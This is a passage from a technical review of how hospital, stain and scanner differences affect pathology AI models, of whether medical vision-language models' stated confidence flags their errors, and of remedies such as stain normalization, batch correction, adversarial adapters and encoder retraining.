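| Dataset | LLaVA-Med | Quilt-LLaVA | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quilt-1M, small images | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
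| PathMMU, small images | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| TCGA, whole slides | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| REG2025, whole slides | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The score averages the effect of the stain change with that of the false history, so it doesn't isolate staining. Quilt-LLaVA's score of 0.72 on PathMMU means that the two differences add up to 0.56, and the stain change could have caused anywhere from none to all of that. The models' ranking also depends on the dataset. MedGemma-4B scores highest of the three on PathMMU but far lower than the other two on TCGA.

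According to the formula, a score below 0.5 means that recoloring altered some of the reports, because neither of the two differences can exceed 1. LLaVA-Med scored 0.30 on Quilt-1M, so its differences add up to 1.40, and at least 0.40 of that must come from the stain change. The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.20 for MedGemma-4B on Quilt-1M and 0.36 on TCGA.

It is less clear whether the diagnoses changed, because the same difference could come from a new diagnosis or a different choice of details. Chen and colleagues also report no comparison between two reports on the same unaltered image, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation in the assistant's wording. They don't specify how strongly they changed the stain.

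A high stability score is ambiguous in the same way as a stable multiple-choice answer, because an assistant that ignored the image would write the same report for both stains. PathGLS partly compensates with a separate grounding score, based on whether the structures named in a report match some part of the image. In the overall score, grounding has a weight of 0.4, and logical consistency and stability have weights of 0.3 each. Dropping stability lowered the overall score's correlation with a ranking of clinical errors by 5.5%, less than dropping either of the other two. Publishing the two parts of the stability score separately, along with results for the wrong image, would make it much more informative about staining.

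### Does the hospital signature reach the words?

A hospital signature in the embeddings can affect an assistant's answer only if it passes through a connector and then the language model. The connector converts the embeddings into a form the language model can process.

In the simplest case, the connector multiplies each embedding by a matrix *P*. If a hospital's stain and scanner shift an embedding from *z* to *z* + *d*, the language model receives *Pz* + *Pd*. The shift disappears if *Pd* = 0, but training does not specifically favor such a matrix. Even if the shift remains, the language model may give it little weight, as a linear classifier can.

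Training on reports could encourage the language model to use the hospital signature, because each hospital has its own reporting style. Khan, Sumon and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CLASP*, using breast cancer slides and reports from TCGA. A linear classifier on UNI2-h embeddings identified the hospital for 92.4% of the test slides, compared with 15.2% for always choosing the most common hospital.

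They then measured how well the hospital predicts the wording of a report, using BLEU-4, which scores overlap in sequences of up to four words. For each slide, they drew 30 random reports from the same hospital and selected the most typical one. These reports scored 0.135, matching the published result of BiGen, a trained report generator. When they instead drew the 30 reports whose findings best matched the patient's, the score was 0.113. On this benchmark, the hospital predicts a report's wording better than the patient's findings do.

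A report generator can therefore score better by recognizing the hospital and imitating its style. Khan and colleagues deliberately use this in their generator. It takes the length and order of a report from training cases with similar images, which typically come from the same hospital, and determines the findings separately from the slide. They separated the two because only 38.7% of the findings in the retrieved reports were true of the new patient, so copying them could lead to serious mistakes. This experiment shows an influence on style and length, but it doesn't test whether a hospital signature changes a diagnosis.

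### When a model compares tissue from two hospitals

Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, come closer to testing the effect on answers. They gave general-purpose models a reference tile and two candidates, one with the same type of tissue from another hospital and one with different tissue from the same hospital. The model had to choose the candidate biologically more similar to the reference, and guessing would be right half the time.

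For three of the models, the same test was run on the image encoder alone, and the candidate whose embedding was closer to the reference's was taken as the choice. The table gives the share of correct choices.

| Model | Lymph node: encoder | Lymph node: answers | Lung: encoder | Lung: answers | Breast: encoder | Breast: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 56% | 68% | 41% | 59% | 33% | 57% |
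| GLM-4.6V | 58% | 61% | 40% | 47% | 48% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 | 60% | 56% | 39% | 53% | 55% | 56% |

Qwen3.5's answers were much better than its encoder's choices, so a strong hospital effect in the encoder doesn't have to dominate the answers. Embedding distance counts all differences between two images, while a language model can learn which ones matter. The improvement was smaller and less consistent for the other two models. GLM-4.6V's encoder is also a poor baseline, because distance between its embeddings evidently isn't a good measure of tissue similarity. Even when all three tiles came from the same hospital, it chose correctly only 37% of the time on lymph nodes and 32% on lung.

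The prompt's instructions to focus on cells and tissue structure and ignore staining and artifacts may account for part of the advantage. With a shorter prompt that only asked which image was more similar, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on lymph nodes fell from 70.5% to 66.8% and GPT-5 Nano's from 59.0% to 55.5%. These differences are small for 400 comparisons, but they suggest that an instruction alone doesn't remove the hospital's influence.

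The answers were still less accurate across hospitals than within one. Qwen3.5 was right 80% of the time on lymph nodes when all three tiles came from the same hospital, and 68% when the matching tile came from another. On breast tissue, its accuracy fell from 86% to 57%. Tiles from one hospital can also come from the same slide, which makes them easier to match, so the hospital may not account for the whole difference.

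The most striking results are for dead breast tissue in TCGA slides. GLM-4.6V recognized the matching tile 98% of the time when it also came from TCGA, but only 2% of the time when it came from another source. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 99% to 16%. A model that couldn't recognize dead tissue would still be right about half the time. When the match came from another source, these models almost always chose a TCGA tile of different tissue instead, so something the TCGA tiles shared must have outweighed the tissue type. Staining or scanning could be responsible, but the sample included only ten TCGA slides, and their dead tissue may also have looked different for biological reasons.

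Direct evidence shows that features linked to a slide's source can affect a multimodal model's answers, but it is an inference that they also change pathology assistants' diagnoses. Zhang and colleagues tested general-purpose models and asked them to compare images, not name a disease. The comparison also deliberately makes cues from the hospital conflict with cues from the tissue, whereas an ordinary question shows only one image.

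### Testing the scanner alone

None of these studies gave an assistant the same slide scanned on two scanners. The few results from new hospitals don't isolate the effect of staining or scanner, because the patients change along with the images. Chen and colleagues report that the overall PathGLS score was lower on private than on public data, by 0.064 for a general-purpose LLaVA model and by 0.009 for Quilt-LLaVA. Khan and colleagues report that their generator also works on lung cancer from hospitals absent from its training.

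SCORPION and PLISM already contain the matched images needed for a better test. Researchers could ask an assistant the same question about every version of a region and count how often the answer changes. They would also need to repeat the question with the same scan and ask it with the wrong image.

Suppose an assistant changes 4% of its answers when it receives the same scan twice, 12% when the scanner changes, and 60% when the image shows the wrong tissue. The scanner then accounts for about 8 percentage points of change, and the assistant clearly uses the image. If the figures were 4%, 5% and 6%, the assistant would look more stable across scanners, but mainly because it hardly used the image.

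## Does an assistant's stated confidence warn of errors?

An assistant that makes mistakes on faded or blurred slides could still be useful if it reported lower confidence in those answers. A laboratory could then accept the confident answers and send the doubtful cases to a pathologist, which researchers call selective prediction. Most assistants will write a confidence from 0 to 100 next to an answer if the prompt asks for one, but the language model generates this stated confidence as text, like the rest of the answer, so it may not match the chance of being right.

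Developers rarely check whether an assistant's stated confidence warns of errors. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 51 models that combine pathology images with language, none of which reports calibrated confidence.

### What the number has to do

Suppose an assistant gets 60 of 100 tiles right, and the laboratory sends the 20 least confident answers to a pathologist. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, about 12 of those 20 are right, and accuracy on the other 80 stays at about 60%. If instead 18 of the 20 are wrong, 58 of the other 80 are right, and accuracy on them rises to 72.5%.

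AUROC is the AUC from earlier sections, calculated here with right and wrong answers in place of positive and negative slides. At 0.5, confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A right and a wrong answer with the same confidence count as half a correctly ranked pair.

Calibration and AUROC measure different properties of stated confidence. An assistant that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is well calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and the laboratory can't tell which answers to check. An assistant that states 99% when right and 95% when wrong is badly overconfident, yet a cutoff between the two values would catch every error. That cutoff could still fail on a new scanner if the assistant's confidence shifted the way classifiers' probabilities do.

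### MedGemma and Gemma-3 on colorectal tissue

*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly by comparing Google's medical model MedGemma-27b with Gemma-3-27b, the general-purpose model Google adapted to make it. Both models classified 10,004 colorectal tiles from one public collection and 7,180 from an external collection with no patients in common. Each tile shows one of nine tissue types, such as tumor, mucus or smooth muscle. The models received a brief description of each type and had to give a label, a confidence and one sentence of reasoning.

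The researchers also ran PLIP and QuiltNet, two image-text matching models trained on pathology images. These don't state a confidence, so the researchers used the probability each model assigned to its chosen description.

To measure the practical benefit, they sent the tiles with the lowest confidence to a simulated pathologist and averaged the accuracy on the remaining tiles as the share sent rose from 0% to 99%. The last column shows how many points higher this average was than when tiles were sent at random. Each cell gives the result for the first collection, then the external one.

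| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of confidence | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27b | 40.6% / 35.2% | 0.499 / 0.528 | −0.4 / +3.7 |
| Gemma-3-27b | 35.5% / 30.9% | 0.698 / 0.709 | +11.4 / +11.5 |
| PLIP | 49.7% / 53.8% | 0.586 / 0.593 | +9.0 / +9.8 |
| QuiltNet | 52.7% / 50.3% | 0.672 / 0.684 | +14.8 / +16.5 |

MedGemma gave 96% of tiles the same confidence, 95 out of 100. Two random tiles therefore tie about 92% of the time (0.96 × 0.96), which keeps the AUROC close to 0.5 however the remaining pairs are ranked. Its confidence also stayed at 95 for most external tiles, although accuracy there was five points lower.

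MedGemma's labels predicted its errors better than its stated confidence did. When it answered "smooth muscle" in the first collection, it was right only 23% of the time, but it was far more reliable on some other tissue types at almost the same stated confidence. Sinhal and colleagues ranked each external tile by how often MedGemma had been right in the first collection when it gave the same label. Accuracy on the tiles left after removing the lowest-ranked ones averaged 57.7%, compared with 38.9% when they ranked by stated confidence.

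Gemma-3 was less accurate but used nine different confidence values and tended to give higher ones when it was right. If a laboratory sent 15% of the first collection to a pathologist, Gemma-3's accuracy on the rest would rise from 35.5% to 40.4%, so most of the accepted answers would still be wrong. The same policy raised the external accuracy of a small network trained on labeled tiles from 91.1% to 96.3%.

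QuiltNet gained more than Gemma-3 from the sorting despite a slightly lower AUROC. AUROC gives every pair of answers equal weight, while the average gain depends more on the most confident answers because they remain in the calculation longest. PLIP's AUROC on the first collection rose from 0.586 to 0.708 when its descriptions used a single template instead of an average of four.

Poor images can't explain the low accuracies. Linear classifiers trained on PLIP's and QuiltNet's embeddings identified about 95% of external tiles correctly.

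### Better calibration without better warnings

Byun (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, also found overconfidence in three families of models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. Using larger models or asking for confidence in different ways did not resolve it. Byun recommends correcting the stated confidence afterwards, using questions with known answers.

A confidence correction fitted to the first collection cut MedGemma's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.553 to about 0.01 on held-out tiles. It did this by giving almost every tile a confidence of about 41%, MedGemma's overall accuracy. A laboratory therefore still couldn't use the scores to tell which answers to check, and it would miss this problem if it looked only at calibration error.

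Another option is to use the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer instead of its stated confidence. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested two small general-purpose models on degraded photographs and found that this probability detected errors almost perfectly, while stated confidence did no better than chance.

On the external tiles, sorting MedGemma's answers by internal probability was worse than random at identifying errors, because the probability was highest for the label that was most often wrong. MedGemma labelled more than half of the tiles smooth muscle, with a mean probability of 0.94, but only 13% of those answers were right. For background and fat, the mean probability was 0.81 to 0.84, and 88% of answers were right. With so few external slides, this reversal could be specific to the sample, but internal probability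 isn't a dependable substitute for stated confidence.

*PathoJev* also uses answer probabilities. Accuracy was 93.2% on the half of SlideBench-TCGA questions with the highest probabilities. However, answering the benchmark's questions may not require the slide. Zhang and colleagues report that SlideChat, an assistant for whole slides, answered 74.8% of a set of these questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. A high probability on such questions may mean only that the wording makes the answer easy to guess.

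### Asking the same question five ways

Sinhal and colleagues also gave MedGemma five versions of the prompt for 1,800 tiles from each collection and measured confidence by the agreement among its answers. They weighted the results to represent the full collections. All five answers agreed for about 11% of tiles, and the shared answer was right for 78% of these tiles in the first collection and 76% in the external one. Where no answer appeared more than twice, the most common one was right for only 18% of tiles in the first collection and 26% in the external one.

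Sorting by agreement gained an average of 12.3 points in the first collection and 10.6 in the external one. Much of that gain comes only when the laboratory sends away most of the tiles. Sending away 30% raised accuracy from 40.0% to 45.4% in the first collection, but only from 34.9% to less than 36% in the external one. Sorting by agreement also takes five queries per tile.

Most of the signal came from one prompt that listed the tissue types alphabetically, required step-by-step reasoning and added rules for telling similar tissues apart. Without it, the gain from agreement fell to 3.3 points in the first collection and disappeared in the external one. Agreement among a separate set of five prompts that differed only in wording produced gains of 10.0 and 5.4 points, so agreement can work without the restructured prompt, though less well on new patients.

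The restructured prompt also made MedGemma's stated confidence useful. The AUROC rose to 0.612 and 0.645, and setting aside low-confidence tiles raised accuracy by an average of 11.2 and 14.1 points, similar to Gemma-3's gains. But accuracy on all tiles fell to about 27% in both collections, so the average accuracy on the remaining tiles was roughly 39% and 42%. With the original prompt, MedGemma was right on 41% and 35% of all tiles, so in the first collection the better confidence didn't make up for the additional mistakes.

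Telling MedGemma to lower its confidence in ambiguous cases barely changed its average stated confidence, which went from 95.2 to 95.1. Sinhal and colleagues had chosen the original prompt for its classification performance in a pilot, without looking at confidence, and that performance showed no sign of the problem.

### Agreement when the image doesn't matter

An assistant can give the same answer across different prompts, or after an image is altered, simply because it is not using the image. This is a concern in pathology because models can answer many benchmark questions without the image.

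*Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports an extreme case in chest X-rays. On one dataset, rewording changed the answers of the model LLaVA-Rad for only 1.5% of questions, but 98.5% of its answers stayed the same both when the question was reworded and when the X-ray was removed. The model was right 82.6% of the time, barely more than the 81% it would have scored by always answering "yes".

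After MedGemma-4B was trained to answer reworded questions consistently, rewording changed its answers on 4.1% of 98 questions from another collection, down from 42.9%. The share of questions that it answered consistently, and answered the same way without the image, rose from 25.5% to 78.6%. Some of those answers probably did draw on the image, because a yes/no answer can easily be the same with and without it. But a laboratory that selected the most consistent version of the model would have picked the one whose answers changed least when the X-ray was missing.

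Sinhal and colleagues checked whether MedGemma's agreement across repeats depended on the image. Without an image, each prompt produced the same answer on all ten repeats, so the prompts alone couldn't have made agreement vary from tile to tile. When they swapped in a tile of another tissue type, 98.6% of answers matched those MedGemma had already given for that tile. Its agreement therefore depended on the image.

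Part of the gain from sorting by agreement depended on color alone. After the researchers shuffled each tile's pixels, which destroys the tissue structure but keeps the colors, sorting by agreement still gained 3.0 points over random. A change in staining could therefore alter the agreement even if the tissue stayed the same, although the study didn't test this.

An assistant that changes its answers isn't necessarily using the image either. SlideChat scored almost the same with and without the slide, yet it changed a quarter of its answers when Zhang and colleagues varied only a framing sentence in the prompt.

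### A small change in staining

The colorectal study provides little evidence about large differences between laboratories. The creators of both collections normalized the colors with Macenko's method before release, which removed much of the stain variation. The collections also share an institution, because the first combines slides from Heidelberg and Mannheim and the external slides come from a Heidelberg tissue bank. The researchers didn't add blur or artifacts.

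The 7,180 external tiles come from only 25 slides. Tiles from one slide share its staining and scan, so they provide much less independent evidence than 7,180 unrelated tiles would. MedGemma's small external gain could easily come from a few slides, while Gemma-3's much larger gain holds up even if tiles from the same slide are very similar.

The comparison doesn't show that medical training made MedGemma's stated confidence unreliable. Both models ran on a remote service that didn't identify their exact versions, so they may have differed in more than medical training. The service also wasn't fully stable, as MedGemma gave a different label for 3% of the tiles in one repeat of the same prompt.

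Larger shifts could make even a useful confidence signal less reliable. *TAP-Path* (2026) warns that uncertainty estimates that look good on familiar data can get worse on slides from elsewhere. Results are somewhat more encouraging for ordinary pathology classifiers. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026), the combined uncertainty of several classifiers still flagged likely errors when the test slides came from a different collection. Comparing one assistant's answers to five prompts is a weaker check, because the same network produces every answer and can repeat its mistake.

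### Confidence when the image gets worse

None of these studies tests whether a pathology assistant lowers its confidence or declines to answer when a slide is blurred, folded or badly stained. A limited search of preprints found no other study that does. The closest evidence comes from studies of other types of medical images.

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models, including versions of MedGemma and Gemma-3, on seven kinds of medical imaging with 18 types of degradation. It measured confidence by how often a model's answers agreed when it was asked the same question ten times, not by a number the model stated. As the images got worse, accuracy fell while confidence stayed high, which widened the gap between them. A good model should have become less confident without refusing every question, because radiologists had set the strongest level of degradation so that diagnosis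 was difficult but still possible.

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, let MedGemma answer "I don't know" about radiology, eye and skin images. They started with images it classified correctly with high confidence, then added blur or noise in steps. When the images were so degraded that MedGemma did no better than always giving the same answer, it still chose a diagnosis or finding for 16 to 100% of them, depending on the type of image and degradation. Another model, Ovis, chose "I don't know" for every undamaged eye image.

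The prompt can also change how often a model declines to answer. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), researchers covered the main lesion in 200 skin images. MedGemma-4B declined to diagnose 12% of them when asked for a direct answer and 72% when asked to describe the image first. Those figures cover only images with the lesion hidden, so a laboratory would also need to know how often asking for a description first makes the model decline a readable image.

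## Can hospital, stain and scanner signatures be removed?

A remedy can change the image before it reaches the encoder, correct the embedding afterwards, or alter the encoder itself. Developers need to check whether it makes it harder to tell which hospital a slide came from, and whether diagnoses stay accurate on slides from other hospitals. Many studies check only the first. Almost all the evidence below concerns encoders and simple classifiers, but one remedy passes the image through a general-purpose multimodal model.

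### Recoloring the image

Stain normalization recolors every slide to match a chosen reference. The Macenko method first estimates the slide's dye colors and strengths. Suppose a pixel contains 2 units of hematoxylin, and the slide's overall hematoxylin strength is 4, compared with 3 for the reference. The software multiplies the 2 units by 3/4 to get 1.5, rescales eosin the same way, and recomputes the pixel with the reference's dye colors.

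Reinhard's method shifts and stretches each color channel until its average and spread match the reference, without separating the dyes. A slide full of tumor is often darker and bluer because it has more nuclei, so matching the averages can remove part of a difference that matters.

Color augmentation randomly changes each tile's colors during training, so a classifier can't rely on one laboratory's shade of pink. But *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, the paper that introduces SPECTRA, points out that neither varying colors this way nor making them more alike across images directly addresses a scanner's optics, resolution or compression, and that both may suppress colors that help with diagnosis.

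In *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Macenko normalization while developing their own remedy, GLMP. They trained linear classifiers to recognize lung tumors on TCGA slides from two sources and tested them on slides from a third. Normalization improved accuracy slightly for some encoders and lowered it slightly for others. After normalization, a classifier could still identify a slide's source from just a few of the directions in which the embeddings varied most.

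Adding real slides from other laboratories to the training set avoids this limit, because those slides differ in more than color. In the sarcoma study by Chai and colleagues, foundation models were particularly robust when training included a small number of slides with varied stains.

### Correcting embeddings hospital by hospital

Batch correction comes from research on gene activity, where samples processed together form a batch and share technical errors. *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* notes that methods such as ComBat and Harmony are hard to apply directly to images because they work on tables of numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers, so researchers can treat each hospital as a batch and correct the embeddings.

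The simplest correction subtracts the hospital's average embedding and adds back the average over all hospitals:

*z*′ = *z* − *m*<sub>hospital</sub> + *m*<sub>all</sub>

ComBat also adjusts the spread of each number in the embedding and makes its estimates for small batches more stable. If a hospital or scanner shifts every embedding by the same amount, subtracting the average removes the shift completely. Scanners may do something close to this. Filiot and colleagues plotted H-Optimus-0 embeddings of the same tissue from seven scanners and found that the clouds of points had similar shapes but different positions.

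The correction needs enough slides from a hospital to estimate that hospital's average, so it can't work on the first slide from a new hospital. It also assumes that the hospitals have similar patients.

The preprint of *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, which introduced PathoROB, proposes a framework for making existing encoders more robust after training. It reports that such corrections considerably reduced the risk of major diagnostic errors but didn't eliminate it.

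### Training an adapter to hide the hospital

Adversarial training removes a hospital's signature by making the hospital difficult to predict. In *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, Zhang (2025) placed a small trainable network, called an adapter, after a frozen encoder. The adapter's output goes to two classifiers, one that predicts the diagnosis and one that predicts the hospital.

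Training normally adjusts every part of a network to reduce its errors. Here, a step called gradient reversal flips the sign of the hospital classifier's adjustments before they reach the adapter. The hospital classifier therefore gets better at recognizing hospitals, while the adapter learns to make that harder. In effect, the adapter minimizes

(diagnosis error) − *λ* × (hospital error)

where *λ* sets how strongly it works against the hospital classifier. After training, only the adapter and the diagnosis classifier remain.

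Zhang tested this on breast cancer slides from the four hospitals that contributed most to TCGA's breast collection. The task was to distinguish ductal from lobular cancer.

| Encoder | Hospital accuracy, before → after | Diagnosis accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 92% → 48% | 87% → 86% |
| H-Optimus-0 | 81% → 34% | 91% → 92% |
| UNI2-h | 79% → 19% | 92% → 92% |
| Virchow | 71% → 18% | 91% → 91% |

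With four equally common hospitals, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The adapter reduced the share of tiles whose hospital could be identified to about that level for UNI2-h and Virchow, but the share was still nearly half for Phikon-v2.

The paper doesn't specify whether the "after" figures came from a newly trained classifier. An adapter can learn to fool the classifier it trained against while leaving information that a new classifier could find. The diagnostic task was also easier than usual, because Zhang kept only tiles that CONCH assigned to the slide's diagnosis with more than 80% confidence. Since the test slides came from the same four hospitals as the training slides, the experiment doesn't show whether the adapter helps at a new hospital.

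*Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a version of the method maintained or improved diagnosis, particularly on data from outside the training domain. But in the GLMP study, adversarial training on lung slides generally lowered accuracy at the hospital left out of training. The number of training hospitals may explain the conflicting results. With only two, an adapter learns to hide the difference between them, but a third may differ from both in some other way.

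### Estimating a scanner's shift from a single slide

SLIDERULER, from Hou and Huang, needs no collection of slides from a new scanner. The researchers developed it on SCORPION's matched scans, with the Aperio AT2 as the reference. To correct one of a slide's ten regions, the method uses the other nine as controls:

1. From the matched training scans, it finds up to 16 directions in which embeddings change most when the scanner changes.
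2. For each control region, it finds the eight most similar regions in a library of AT2 images, ignoring the scanner directions.
3. It measures how far each control lies from the average of its eight matches along the scanner directions, and takes the median over the nine controls.
4. A formula fitted to the training scans converts this median into an estimate of the tenth region's shift, and the method subtracts the estimate.

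The table shows the average distance between a region's embedding and the embedding of the same region scanned on the AT2, for two encoders, Prost40M and DistillPath. The last column gives results for a simpler alternative that applies one linear correction to every slide.

| Encoder | Scanner included in training | No correction | SLIDERULER | One correction for all slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
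| Prost40M | Yes | 18.7 | 11.5 | 9.6 |
| Prost40M | No | 18.7 | 13.9 | 13.3 |
| DistillPath | Yes | 17.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| DistillPath | No | 17.6 | 14.7 | 15.4 |

SLIDERULER reduced the distance by 16.3 to 38.5%. Only 6.3 to 8.9% of that reduction depended on taking the nine controls from the same slide. The rest remained when Hou and Huang replaced them with regions from another slide scanned on the same machine.

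For Prost40M, the single linear correction brought embeddings closer to their AT2 versions on average, but less reliably than SLIDERULER. On scanners absent from training, it moved 19.6% of regions noticeably farther away, compared with 3.1% for SLIDERULER.

A shorter distance doesn't prove that diagnoses become more consistent, and Hou and Huang couldn't test this on real slides. They had planned to compare prostate cancer grades, but at most six patients met the requirements for training, below their minimum of ten. In a simulation with a grading classifier that was sensitive to the scanner, 56.7% of grades changed without correction, compared with 15.7% after a version of the method was applied. When the simulated classifier was already robust, the correction barely improved its grades.

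### Retraining the encoder on matched scans

SPECTRA changes the encoder so that the same tissue gets similar embeddings whatever the stain and scanner. It trains on PLISM's matched images. At each training step, it picks two combinations of stain and scanner and 900 locations on the slide, which gives 1,800 tiles. It then compares a tile from one combination with all 900 tiles from the other, one of which shows the same location. Training moves the embeddings of that matching pair closer together and farther from the other 899.

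In simplified form, the loss for one tile is

loss = −ln( *e*<sup>*s*<sub>match</sub>/*τ*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sup>*s*<sub>*j*</sub>/*τ*</sup> )

Here *s*<sub>*j*</sub> is the similarity between the tile and candidate *j*, with a maximum of 1, and *s*<sub>match</sub> is the similarity to the matching tile. The sum covers all 900 candidates, and *τ* is fixed at 0.07. With only two candidates, the loss is about 0.21 if the matching tile has a similarity of 0.9 and the other has 0.8. If the matching tile's similarity falls to 0.7 and the other stays at 0.8, the loss rises to about 1.64. A small *τ* makes the loss sensitive to such differences, so training concentrates on wrong tiles that score almost as high as the matching tile.

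All 900 candidates share one stain and one scanner, so the encoder can't use either to find the match and has to rely on the tissue.

SPECTRA freezes the encoder's original weights and trains small additions to them using LoRA, which changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two narrow matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, which has a million numbers, the narrow matrices are 1,000 by 32 and 32 by 1,000 and have 64,000 numbers in total. Across the seven encoders, the additions were 2.7 to 4.4% of the encoder's size. Training needs no diagnoses or hospital names, and the encoder still works on single tiles afterwards, as it did before.

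Carloni and colleagues had already used matched scans for a narrower purpose in their method, ScanGen. They trained a small network between a frozen encoder and a classifier for one lung cancer mutation, so they didn't produce an encoder that others could reuse for different tasks.

### What SPECTRA improves and what it worsens

The average PathoROB index rose for all seven encoders, by 0.048 for Virchow2 and by 0.366 for Phikon-v2. Afterwards, six of the seven scored between 0.89 and 0.91, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.84. Most of the improvement came from Camelyon.

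The researchers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training and which version of each encoder to keep, so these gains aren't independent evidence. This selection favors versions that happen to do well on PathoROB, but it probably explains little of the largest gains. In a separate experiment without it, Phikon-v2 still scored 0.80 to 0.82 after 750 steps, far above its original 0.47. The selection could matter more for Virchow2, whose gain was much smaller.

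The encoders also got better at finding the same tile in another scan. When tested with a stain or scanner absent from training, they found the right tile at least 99% of the time when the scanner changed and 88 to 93% of the time when the stain changed. But training had included the same pieces of tissue under other conditions, so these results don't show how well the encoders would match tiles from new tissue.

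Three other benchmarks were not used to choose the versions. On HEST, which measures how well a simple model predicts gene activity from tiles, the average correlation with measured activity rose by 0.002 to 0.017. On 38 slide classification tasks from the CPTAC collection, such as predicting mutations and tumor grade, the average AUC rose by 0.009 to 0.038. These gains were modest but occurred for every encoder, although Virchow's gain on HEST was within the variation between training runs.

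On THUNDER, a collection of tile tasks, linear classifiers improved for six of the seven encoders, but average calibration error increased for four. For three of them, Midnight-12k, Virchow2 and UNI2-h, the increase exceeded the variation between training runs. Much of the increase came from two small breast datasets, BACH and BRACS. On BACH, which has 132 test images, UNI2-h's calibration error rose from 8.4% to 23.4%, even though its classifications improved. Without BRACS, average calibration would have worsened only for Midnight-12k and UNI2-h. A laboratory that relies on a probability threshold would need to recheck it after replacing the encoder.

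Accuracy also fell on TCGA-uniform, a task with 32 classes. The researchers tried three simple kinds of classifier on each of the seven encoders, and 20 of the 21 combinations got worse, by 5.0 points on average. The old classifiers may have relied on TCGA's hospital signatures, in which case their higher scores overstated how well they could classify tissue. SPECTRA may also have removed useful information about the tissue. Testing the same classes on slides from outside TCGA would help distinguish these explanations.

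### Other ways to change the encoder

Filiot and colleagues also retrained ten existing encoders and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. The table compares their results with SPECTRA's for the five encoders that both studies tested. Where the studies reported different original scores for an encoder, the table gives both.

| Encoder | PathoROB index: original | SPECTRA | Filiot and colleagues | HEST correlation: original | SPECTRA | Filiot and colleagues |
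|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.375 | 0.391 | 0.394 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.395 | 0.412 | 0.417 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.403 | 0.409 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.415 | 0.423 | 0.429 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.414 | 0.424 | 0.429 |

The results are so similar that neither recipe has a clear advantage in robustness, though Filiot and colleagues' recipe has slightly higher HEST scores throughout. Others can't repeat their work from the preprint, which, according to the SPECTRA paper, didn't disclose the training objective, data or settings as of September 2026. Filiot and colleagues have released two of the retrained encoders, Phaet (from Phikon-v2) and Mascaret (from Midnight-12k), so other researchers can at least test those.

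The 43% average increase in performance in their abstract matches the average improvement in the encoders' summed ranks on three leaderboards. The scores themselves changed much less. The average HEST correlation rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Calibration on THUNDER improved for five encoders and worsened for the other five. UNI2-h's calibration improved, although SPECTRA had made it worse, so a more robust encoder doesn't have to be less well calibrated.

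After retraining, Phikon-v2's Camelyon embeddings grouped more by the presence of cancer than by hospital. When Filiot and colleagues clustered the embeddings without labels, the clusters' agreement with the hospitals fell from 0.46 to 0.01, and their agreement with the presence of cancer rose from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five hospitals had supplied data for the retraining. The method worked less well on the older Phikon, whose agreement with the presence of cancer on Camelyon rose only from 0.01 to 0.24.

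Filiot and colleagues argue that correcting the final embeddings can't fully replace retraining. They used SCORPION to measure how well H-Optimus-0 matched tissue across scanners at each stage of the network. The original encoder became good at this only in its last few layers, while the retrained one reached the same level about eight layers earlier and ended higher. This evidence is indirect because they didn't compare retraining with correcting the final embeddings. Hou and Huang's results suggest the same conclusion, since even their most effective correction removed less than half of the average distance between scanners.

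An encoder can also learn from altered images instead of matched scans. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) used strong image augmentation to train DoRA adapters, which resemble LoRA adapters but adjust the size and direction of the weights separately. The adapted encoders showed fewer signs of dataset-specific information, and the researchers conclude that the features "may" be more robust. Augmentation is easier to arrange than rescanning slides, but it covers only the changes that software can imitate.

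H0-mini was trained to copy the much larger H-Optimus-0. Filiot and colleagues measured an average PathoROB index of 0.81 for both, so the small encoder lost no robustness by this measure. Copying needs a good encoder to copy, and retraining raised robustness more. It took H-Optimus-0 to 0.92 and H0-mini to 0.87, though H0-mini then did slightly worse on THUNDER.

### When hospital and diagnosis go together

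The main objection to all these remedies is that they might remove the disease along with the hospital. Batch correction shows how this can happen. In the earlier example, hospital A supplied 90 tumor tiles and 10 normal ones, and hospital B the reverse. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for tumor and 0 for normal tissue at both hospitals, so it contains no technical signature at all. Its average is 0.9 at A and 0.1 at B. Subtracting these averages gives:

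| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tumor at A (90 tiles) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Normal at A (10 tiles) | 0 | −0.9 |
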